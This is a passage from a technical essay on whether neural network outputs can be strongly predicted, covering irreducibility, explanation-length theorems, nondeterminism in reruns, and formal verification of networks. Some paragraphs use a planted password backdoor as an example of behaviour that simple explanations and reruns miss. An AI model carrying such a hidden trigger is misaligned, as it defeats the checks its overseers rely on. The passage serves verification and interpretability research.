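Networks show both possibilities. If every layer only multiplied and added, a hundred layers would reduce to a single grid of weights that could be calculated once and reused for every input. ReLU prevents this because which units output zero depends on the input. Even with ReLU, though, a network can have a shortcut. In the two-unit network from earlier, if x₁ is positive and x₂ is smaller than x₁, the output simplifies to 2·x₂ − x₁ as long as both units are active. Working through the other cases shows that, for positive inputs, the network outputs "yes" exactly when x₂ lies between half of x₁ and twice x₁, a rule that can be applied without calculating h₁ or h₂.

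Irreducibility is a modest obstacle to predicting a single forward pass, because the number of layers is fixed and the amount of computation is known in advance. A simple dense network needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a billion weights would mean about two billion operations per token. Whether or not a shorter computation would give the same output, a computer can carry out the full one.

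Long generation fits Wolfram's description better. The network needs the first 9,999 generated tokens to compute the 10,000th, so the obvious way to derive that token is to repeat the whole run. Nobody has shown that every long text requires repeating the run. If a user asks for the numbers from 1 to 10,000, we can guess what comes in the middle without generating the beginning. But the guess assumes that the model will count correctly, so it is only a weak prediction unless someone proves that assumption.

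Claims about all inputs raise a different problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, too many to run even if each run is fast. A forecaster needs an argument that covers many prompts at once, like the rule for the small network.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale facts, but only by simulation. A model's tendency to reverse its conclusion halfway through a long answer might be an example. Such a property can still be predicted in the strong sense, because a step-by-step simulation is a valid derivation. The simulation counts as a forecast only if it finishes before the system does, so the forecaster needs a faster machine, an earlier start, or a way to delay the system.

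Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's condition is too easy to meet, because a system could meet it by producing a patternless jumble that nobody can derive except by simulation. Berenstain therefore also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list captures them. On this view, people can describe the pattern in a weakly emergent property once they have seen it, even if they couldn't have derived it without running the system.

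### How much a simpler explanation must get wrong

The Complexity Gap Theorem, proved in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), limits how short a description of an AI system can be if it must always give the same answer as the system. This limit matters to a forecaster who can't repeat a billion-weight calculation by hand and needs a shorter description. The theorem treats the system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g with the same inputs and outputs. The complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input.

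The proof is by contradiction. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and f could not be more complex than g.

K(f) can be much smaller than the weight file. The rule that x₂ must lie between half and twice x₁ uses none of the small network's six weights, yet it reproduces every answer for positive inputs. A billion-weight network might likewise compute something with a much shorter exact description. No general method can calculate K, so we usually can't tell whether a proposed explanation is simple enough for the theorem to apply.

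When it does apply, it guarantees only that a simpler explanation will be wrong about at least one input. Consider a program that reads strings of 1,000 bits and answers "no" to all of them except one randomly chosen password. The program is complex because any accurate description of it must in effect contain the password. The explanation "it always answers no" is far simpler and is wrong about one input in roughly 10³⁰¹. That explanation is excellent for most purposes, but if an attacker planted the password to unlock forbidden behaviour, the input it gets wrong may be the only one that matters.

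This example contradicts one of Rao's stronger claims, a lemma stating that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero, even when the average covers only some of the possible inputs. If the password is not among those inputs, "always no" has an average error of zero. Rao also argues that for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on a quarter of the inputs. But a program could store nearly the whole table and guess the few missing entries, making very few errors. His counting argument does work for explanations shorter than about 18 per cent of the table.

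The same gap weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. He derives this from the worst-case error across all inputs. A regulator who cares about the average error on inputs that occur in practice might get all three for some systems.

Other results in the paper are more encouraging. By Rao's worst-case measure, the best explanation of a model near one input is never worse than the best explanation of the same complexity for all inputs. And if a model's output changes gradually, the length of an adequate explanation depends on how many ways the real inputs vary. If each input has 1,000 measurements but the inputs vary in only 10 ways, Rao's bound grows with the 10th power of the required precision instead of the 1,000th. Even then, dividing each of the 10 dimensions into 10 parts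 gives 10 billion regions, so the explanation might not be readable.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the argument to systems that produce probabilities, such as language models. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision. For an input x and an answer y, they prove that

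−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y, |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, L is the maximum number of bits per character, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant. The formula holds because someone with the explanation can calculate which answers are probable and give those answers short codes. The explanation and the code together describe y, so their combined length can't be much less than C(y|x).

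Suppose a good answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation then needs nearly 8,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, which a person could read in a minute or two. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the answer's length. For a "yes" or "no", the inequality therefore requires almost no bits of explanation.

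Suzuki and Wang conclude that in complex settings, people who want both good AI and readable explanations should give up complete faithfulness. Their inequality supports this conclusion best for long outputs such as images. As it stands, it doesn't show that a faithful explanation of a chatbot must be anywhere near as long as its weights, and it places no limit on explanations that are only mostly faithful.

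### Limits of principle and limits of cost

The reversing device limits strong prediction in principle. It reads any forecast announced to it and does the opposite, so no amount of knowledge or computing power lets a forecaster announce a true one. The halting problem sets another such limit, because no program can determine, for every program with unlimited memory, whether it will halt. Neither limit prevents a forecaster from deriving the output of one bounded run without telling the system.

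Computational irreducibility affects only how much computation a strong prediction takes, though that can be enough to put the prediction out of reach. A forward pass through a billion weights is feasible and checking 10⁹⁴ prompts is not, yet both are finite calculations that would yield strong predictions. The Complexity Gap Theorem sets a limit in principle on compression, because no description simpler than the model, in Rao's sense, can give the right output for every input. The full weights are not a simplification, so this limit does not apply to them. A simpler description can still support strong predictions if it covers only some inputs or predicts something less specific than the exact output.

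## Running an exact copy of the model

The simplest way to make a strong prediction about a neural network is to run an exact copy on the same input and read off the result. An exact copy is a second instance of a model that matches the first in everything that affects its output. The forecast rests on three premises:

1. The specification leaves only one possible output.
2. The copy meets the specification, and it answered "yes".
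3. The original will meet the same specification when it runs.

The original will therefore answer "yes". The computer does the arithmetic that someone would otherwise do by hand, so the forecaster doesn't have to look at any of the weights. But she has to know that the copy matches the original, and for a language model that takes much more than identical weight files.

### What the copy has to match

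Customers who pay a company to run a model may want to check that they are getting the model it advertises. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose a way to do this by recomputing the output. Their specification includes the architecture and weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the random seed. A formal definition by Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, also covers every feature of the hardware and software that can change a computed value. For a language model, the full list looks like this:

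| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every activation depends on them |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | The network receives tokens, not text |
| Full prompt | Hidden instructions, earlier messages and formatting markers all reach the network |
| Sampling settings and random seed | The settings determine the probabilities, and the seed determines the draw |
| Number format | It determines how coarsely the computer rounds |
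| Order of arithmetic | Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms |
| Batch size | The number of requests a server processes together can change that order |
| Expert routing, in some models | It selects which weights process each token |
| Tool results, for an agent | They become part of the input to every later step |

A copy of a model can receive different input from the original even when the text is the same, which is easy to overlook. For example, a model might generate "unable" as the two tokens "un" and "able", although its tokenizer would encode the word as a single token. Someone who pasted the visible conversation into a copy would then give it one token where the original had two. *T1* (2026), which describes a way of training agents, avoids this problem by keeping the tokens that the model sampled.

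Random sampling doesn't prevent an exact copy, because the same seed produces the same "random" numbers. In one common method, which Karvonen and colleagues describe, the software adds noise to each token's score and picks the token i with the highest total:

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the score, gᵢ is noise that the seed determines, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. Suppose "yes" has a score of 0.6, "no" has a score of 0, and T is 1. The probability of "yes" is then about 0.65, as in the earlier example. If the seed gives noise of 0.1 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", the totals are 0.7 and 0.9, and the software picks "no". Someone who knows the seed can forecast this less likely answer with certainty, but only by running the generator, because no other available algorithm predicts its numbers, according to *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*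 (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024).

Two runs with the same weights and prompt often produce different text, even at temperature 0. In theory the text should be the same, because at that setting the software always picks the token with the highest score.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of a format with three decimal digits. In this format, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the last digits of 1253.4. What gets lost depends on which numbers the computer adds first. In the floating-point format that most programming languages use,

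- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it is lost. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. The company also summed the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which split long sums among many processors. Servers group requests from different users into batches, and the batch size can affect how the software splits each sum. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy.

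Researchers disagree about why the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the timing of parallel processes can change the order of addition from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose order depends on which processor finishes first. In its test, a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. On this account, a server would return the same answers if it received the same set of requests, and answers vary because each prompt is processed in a batch with other users' changing requests. This would make prediction easier, since an operator can control the batch much more easily than the timing of parallel processes. But an ordinary user can't see the rest of the batch, and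 her prompt and the weights alone don't determine the answer.

Rounding can have larger effects in mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain alternative blocks of weights, known as experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), small numerical differences can change which experts score highest at any layer, so different weights process the token. The choice may also depend on other users' requests, because some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes a fix for training in which the software records the experts each token used and reuses them in a later run. This removes one difference between the runs, but the rest of the arithmetic may still differ.

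### How one token changes the rest

Suppose the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by a gap m, and rounding changes their scores by e₁ and e₂. The runner-up overtakes if

e₂ − e₁ > m

Most gaps between the top two tokens' scores are too large for rounding differences to change which token the model picks. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on 100 maths prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. The texts diverged for 59 prompts. For these, the median gap at the point they examined was about 0.00001, and 30 were exact ties in BF16. For matched prompts whose texts agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

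Yuan and colleagues show one such near-tie. On one hardware setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The two runs then had different words in their inputs, so their later scores could differ by much more than a rounding error.

A one-word difference between two runs of an agent can lead one to succeed and the other to fail. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a program for searching files. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent on the same programming task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched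 a whole directory and fixed the problem. The runs split before either had used a tool, so the tools didn't cause the split, but they then returned different results to the two runs, which pushed them further apart.

### How often reruns differ

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A forecaster who ignored the batch could have predicted "Queens" and been right in 99.2 per cent of the runs, but no single forecast of the whole text could have been right in more than 7.8 per cent.

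The company then used "batch-invariant" software, which adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were identical.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, testing four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model produced diverging texts on more than 90 per cent of a set of maths problems in BF16, but on only 2.2 per cent in FP32, which uses 32 bits per number and rounds much less. On a harder test with 30 problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups in BF16 and zero in FP32. An inexact copy is more likely to match the original in FP32, but a match isn't guaranteed, and FP32 takes about twice the memory and time.

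A model can produce identical outputs on every run on one machine and still differ from a copy running elsewhere. With fixed hardware and settings, Du and colleagues got bit-for-bit repeatable results within each of two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. But when they compared the two formats, between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts gave different texts, depending on the model and test. Developers may change the format without noticing, since a program's default settings can determine it.

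How much a change of format matters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. When the format changed, Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models in the study, wrote the same program token for token in only 26.2 per cent of cases on a coding test, but the two versions had the same pass-or-fail result 97.6 per cent of the time. On a maths test, changing the format altered whether the model's final answer was correct for 19 per cent of problems.

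Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts by agents at programming tasks, with ten runs for each combination of model, software and temperature. In one combination at temperature 0, the agent solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of tasks, depending on the run. Temperature 0 delayed the first difference between runs but didn't consistently make success rates more stable.

### Making reruns exact

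Making a model repeat its output exactly usually slows it down. In a Thinking Machines Lab test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with an improved version of the lab's batch-invariant software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's throughput fell by 56 per cent when one request needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower code. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant. The server can then keep using most of the faster code, provided that a request's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch or on the other requests in it.

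Besides varying the batch size, servers may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic only if, despite these variations, two requests with the same configuration, prompt and initial sampler state get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, offer modes meant to achieve this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. Qin and colleagues tested each mode with two alternative implementations of attention. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed all 784 comparisons. The fourth matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating a text token by token and processing the same text all at once. With Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations failed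 some comparisons of every type. A tiny difference in scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but the failures show that 1,000 identical completions in a test of batching don't prove that a copy is exact.

Qin and colleagues therefore built their own serving program, Vosti, and proved that it is deterministic. One part of the proof shows, step by step, that scheduling and storage never change the values that go into a request's calculations. The other shows that the main calculations always use the same operations in the same order. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it doesn't cover copies that use different hardware or number formats.

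A deterministic program can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zeros would meet the definition of determinism. Such a bug is a problem for users, but not for predicting the output by running an exact copy, because the copy has the same bug. Someone who worked out the answer from the model's mathematical definition would miss the bug's effect.

Ladkin and colleagues note that software that is deterministic in theory may give different results on a real processor because of faults, heat or humidity. An exact rerun still gives a strong prediction, but it assumes that both machines work normally.

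Outsiders can't inspect a company's servers to see which model it is running. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation used the weights the company promised, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Copies that leave something out

If a copy leaves out anything that could change the forecast outcome, its prediction is weak, though it may be very accurate. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed texts with the original seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched despite small numerical differences. Their method checks each token using the tokens that the original model had already produced, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next check. Someone forecasting a text doesn't have those tokens, and with independent errors at that rate she would get 300 tokens in a row right only about 0.2 per cent of the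 time.

An inexact copy can sometimes support a strong prediction of a single token. Suppose someone proves that rounding can't change any score by more than 0.01, and the leading token is 5 points ahead. Rounding can then close the gap by at most 0.02, so at temperature 0 the model must choose that token. The forecaster needs a proven limit because a measurement of typical rounding errors wouldn't rule out a much larger one.

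If the forecaster's copy lacks only the seed, she can make a strong prediction of the probabilities but not of the text. To find the probability of a particular text, she multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. She could instead estimate it by running the copy 100 times with different seeds and counting how often that answer appears, but her prediction of the true probability would then be weak.

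### Does a rerun count as a forecast?

Running a copy predicts the model's behaviour, rather than only repeating it, if the copy runs first. For example, an operator could hold back a request for a minute, run it on the copy and write down the answer before the original model received the request. That meets Hempel and Oppenheim's condition for a prediction, and it may be the only option if the computation is irreducible.

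Running the copy before the original can make it harder to keep the copy exact. A faster type of GPU might finish sooner but add numbers in a different order, so it is safer to use identical hardware and start earlier. Checking a text that already exists can be quicker because the network can process all its tokens together, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than generating them. This doesn't work for a forecast, because the tokens aren't available yet.

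Agents are harder to forecast by running a copy because the copy's actions may change the world. If the copy books the last seat on a flight, the original will find the flight full. The forecaster could stop the copy from making real bookings and supply the tool results herself, but then she has to know what the real tools will return. Otherwise, her strong prediction holds only if the real tools return the results she supplied.

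Even a perfect rerun predicts the model's output for only one input. Changing a comma in the prompt means running the copy again. A general rule, like the one for the two-unit network, covers many inputs at once.

Running an exact copy also doesn't explain the model's behaviour, and it works just as well for someone who never looks at the internals. If an attacker has planted a secret password in the model, the copy will respond to it exactly as the original does, but the forecaster won't find this out unless she happens to try the password.

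## Proofs and estimates calculated from the weights

No number of exact reruns will cover every point in a continuous range of inputs. A proof can cover them all at once. The forecaster describes a set of inputs X, uses the weights to calculate limits on the outputs those inputs can produce, and checks that everything within the limits counts as the same answer. If f is the network's function and Y is the set of outputs that count as "yes", she proves that

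for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

She can then make a strong prediction for any input in X, even if she doesn't know which input the network will receive. If X contains a planted password that changes the answer to "no", the statement is false, so no valid proof of it exists.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to calculate such limits is to replace every number in the forward pass with a range. Suppose the two-unit network will receive an input with x₁ between 0.95 and 1.05 and x₂ between 0.75 and 0.85.

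- 2·x₁ − x₂ is smallest at (0.95, 0.85) and largest at (1.05, 0.75), so h₁ lies between 1.05 and 1.35.
- x₁ − x₂ is smallest and largest at the same two points, so h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
- The output is h₁ − 3·h₂, so it is at least 1.05 − 0.9 = 0.15 and at most 1.35 − 0.3 = 1.05.

Every possible output is above 0, so every input in the region gets "yes". The calculation takes about as much work as two forward passes, although the region contains infinitely many inputs.

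The method fails on a slightly larger region. If x₁ can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, then h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.5, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and the calculated range for the output is −0.3 to 1.5. That range includes both answers, so the method can't prove either one.

The lower limit of −0.3 doesn't show that any input gets "no", either. It combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no input produces both. h₁ is 0.9 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 0.9, and h₂ is 0.4 only when x₁ is 1.1 and x₂ is 0.7.

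Someone who understands how the network works can prove more from the same weights over the same region. In this region x₁ is never below x₂, so the shortcut found earlier applies and the output is 2·x₂ − x₁. Its smallest value is 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3, so every input gets "yes". The proof succeeds because it accounts for how the two units' contributions partly cancel.

### How verifiers tighten the bounds

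Programs called verifiers can find some of these cancellations automatically. One common tool is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by an amount between −1 and 1. For the larger region, we can write x₁ as 1 + 0.1a and x₂ as 0.8 + 0.1b, where a and b are the amounts. Then

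- h₁ = 1.2 + 0.2a − 0.1b
- h₂ = 0.2 + 0.1a − 0.1b
- output = 0.6 − 0.1a + 0.2b

The smallest possible output is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, the same as before. Both units are written in terms of the same a and b, so the calculation can't give the input two different values at once. The result is exact here because both units stay active throughout the region. If a unit is active for some inputs and not for others, the verifier has to enclose its outputs in a larger shape, which loosens the bounds.

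We can also split the region and bound each piece separately. Cutting the larger region into quarters and using plain intervals gives lower limits of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The last limit is too low, because an output of 0 counts as "no". Halving that quarter along x₁ gives limits of 0.15 and 0.1, which completes the proof. This takes more arithmetic but no understanding of the network.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each would produce about 10⁹²⁵ pieces. A verifier can instead split according to which units are active, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifying such properties is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks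 are therefore usually sound, meaning that anything they prove is true, but incomplete, meaning that they may fail to prove a true property, as plain intervals did for the larger region.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a transformer leads to better proofs of its performance. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, no multi-layer perceptron, and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

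The researchers then worked out how these models find the largest number. The attention a number gets grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so a number gets nearly 500 times as much attention as one that is five lower. The model then copies whatever it attends to. A number's position in the list hardly matters.

The model has only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check every one. Gross and colleagues compared this brute-force proof with 101 shorter strategies. Each strategy calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy across all inputs.

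| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy checks only lists that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For this architecture, Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right about all the simplified versions of a list, it is right about the list itself. For (10, 20, 50, 30), one simplified version replaces the 20 with another 10. The strategy needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

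The last two rows differ because of the same problem that made plain intervals fail. Some proofs need the minimum of a sum of two terms that depend on the same variable. Minimising each term separately is quick but may use a different value of that variable in each. The correction moves most of the second term's dependence on the variable into the first term before minimising, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

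A guarantee of 95.3 per cent is a strong prediction about how many answers will be right, but not about which ones. To make a strong prediction about a particular list, the forecaster has to confirm that the list passed the check. If it didn't, the model may still answer correctly, but she can't tell from this proof whether it will.

Gross and colleagues found that proofs that relied on more understanding were generally shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the simplified account matched the model more closely. They measured the match by how close the attention scores came to depending only on a number's size. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, the match accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

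The biggest obstacle was the small part of each calculation that the researchers' account left unexplained. The attention scores come from multiplying several grids of weights. Simplifying the final product introduces only a small error, but simplifying each grid separately and allowing for the worst combination of errors gives a limit orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless. In a deep network, an error of 0.001 that could at worst double at each of 20 layers would have a limit of about 1,000, even if it never actually grew. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, some true claims about large networks will have only very long proofs.

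*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations. A program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. A good explanation yields a tight limit with little computation. Follow-up work has applied the method to networks that learn modular addition (where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock) and related operations from group theory. These networks are still small, and their tasks have exact mathematical answers. The original study also left out multi-layer perceptrons and normalisation (a step that rescales activations), both of which ordinary language models use in every layer.

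### Circuits with guarantees

Another way to use understanding is to prove that a small part of a network can stand in for the whole. A circuit is a part that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Suppose someone proposes that only h₁ matters to the two-unit network near (1, 0.8), and replaces h₂ with the constant 0.2. The simplified output is h₁ − 0.6. In the smaller region from earlier, h₂ is always within 0.1 of 0.2, so the simplified output is always within 0.3 of the real one. The simplified output is also at least 1.05 − 0.6 = 0.45, so the real output is at least 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15, and the answer is "yes".

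Within this region, the observer's rule that "h₁ above 1 means yes" supports strong predictions, because it now rests on a proof rather than on her 200 runs. The restriction to this region is necessary because at (2, 0.5), which lies outside it, the simplified output would be 2.9, but the real output is −1.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this automatically for image classifiers. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to prove that their scores never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, δ. Their program starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the match. If no score differs by more than δ and the circuit's top score leads by more than 2δ, the full network necessarily assigns the same category.

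They compared this with the usual approach, which checks the match only on sampled inputs. The usual approach took less than a second per circuit, but only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of its circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance across the surrounding region. All the proved circuits did, as the proofs guaranteed. They were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons against 12.6 on a test with handwritten digits. Proving them took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, depending on the dataset.

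A circuit can match a network on every input someone tries and still differ from it on inputs very close to those. Running the verifier takes up most of the computation in Hadad and colleagues' method, so the method works only on networks that verifiers can handle.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like most of the leading programs, it combines bounds on each layer with splitting. The table shows its results for some of the networks.

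| Network | Weights and offsets | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifier for small images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. The winner proved every claim about VGG16, which has 138 million weights, but settled only 61.5 per cent of the claims about much smaller transformers. Attention multiplies activations by one another, which is harder to bound than the sums and ReLUs in VGG16. The transformers had only two or three layers, and the claims concerned changes of at most 1/255 to any input value. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest claims, so 61.5 per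 cent probably understates how often a verifier would succeed on similar claims chosen at random.

Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims. The significance of this result is hard to judge because the benchmark's designers had removed the claims they could refute, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the main track, 10 of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

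Even the winner gave one such answer, on a test where the designers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples. If a verifier reports a proof that doesn't exist, its forecast isn't strong, because the forecast doesn't follow from the weights. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may reduce their accuracy. One network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 per cent that the classification would stay correct under small changes to the image. Another network of the same design, trained for larger changes, classified 57.2 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and its proved accuracy under those larger changes was 35.5 per cent.

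### Why language models are harder

A claim about a chatbot has to cover far too many texts to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that only runs the model, without using its structure, may have to try every text the claim covers. Proofs about long inputs therefore need a set of texts with a compact description, such as all texts that match a certain pattern, and a way to reason about the whole set at once.

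One way to try to avoid this problem is to limit how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits become too pessimistic as they accumulate over layers, and that they stop attention from focusing sharply enough to carry out precise algorithms. They also measure distances between the numbers that represent tokens, not differences between texts. A text can't change by a tiny amount in the way an image's pixels can, because the smallest possible change replaces, adds or removes a whole token.

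Some partial results exist for real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves claims about attention in the first two of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. The claims hold for small ranges of activations around particular inputs. They are strong predictions about an early step in the calculation, but not about the text the model will write.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that no provable guarantees exist for alignment techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It expresses optimism that verifiers will eventually prove individual properties of models with billions of weights. The competition results give this some support, since VGG16 is already large, but they also suggest that progress on image classifiers may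 not transfer easily to transformers.

### Estimates that use every weight

Proofs become loose because they must allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead calculate what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has worked on this idea for several years. According to its paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Christiano and colleagues asked in 2022 whether there is a general framework for deductive estimates that give probabilities. A natural starting point is to treat quantities as independent until there is a reason not to.

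As an example, suppose the two-unit network's inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from the larger region, where x₁ runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from 0.7 to 0.9. We want to know how often the network will answer "no".

1. From the weights, h₁ has an average of 1.2 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 0.0167. The corresponding figures for h₂ are 0.2 and 0.0067.
2. If h₁ and h₂ were independent, the output would have an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.0167 + 9 × 0.0067, or about 0.077. That is a standard deviation of about 0.28.
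3. If the output also followed a bell curve, it would be 0 or less about 1.5 per cent of the time.

The true figure is zero, because the earlier proof showed that every input in this region gets "yes". The estimate is too high because h₁ and h₂ tend to rise and fall together, which makes the output vary less. Allowing for this correlation reduces the standard deviation to 0.13 and the estimate to about two in a million. But a bell curve never reaches zero, so this method can't prove that "no" is impossible.

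Assuming independence can also lead to underestimating a danger. If two units each become active on one input in 1,000, and a harmful output requires both to be active, the estimate is one in a million. If the same inputs activate both units, the true probability is one in 1,000.

These estimates are weak predictions even though they start from complete information. The weights and the distribution of inputs fix the true probability, so the forecaster meets the first condition for a strong prediction. She fails the second because her figure of 1.5 per cent doesn't follow from the weights and the distribution. She can't repair the argument by adding to her specification that h₁ and h₂ are independent. The weights and the distribution already imply that they aren't, so the enlarged specification would contradict itself.

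Such estimates would be most useful for rare outputs. An output with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 1,000 ordinary test runs, but a widely used model may still produce it every day.

A forecaster who assumes that two activations are independent can pair every value of one observed in the same 1,000 runs with every observed value of the other. This gives a million pairs, and some of them may produce the rare output even though none of the runs did. If the assumption is wrong, the pairs may be unrealistic.

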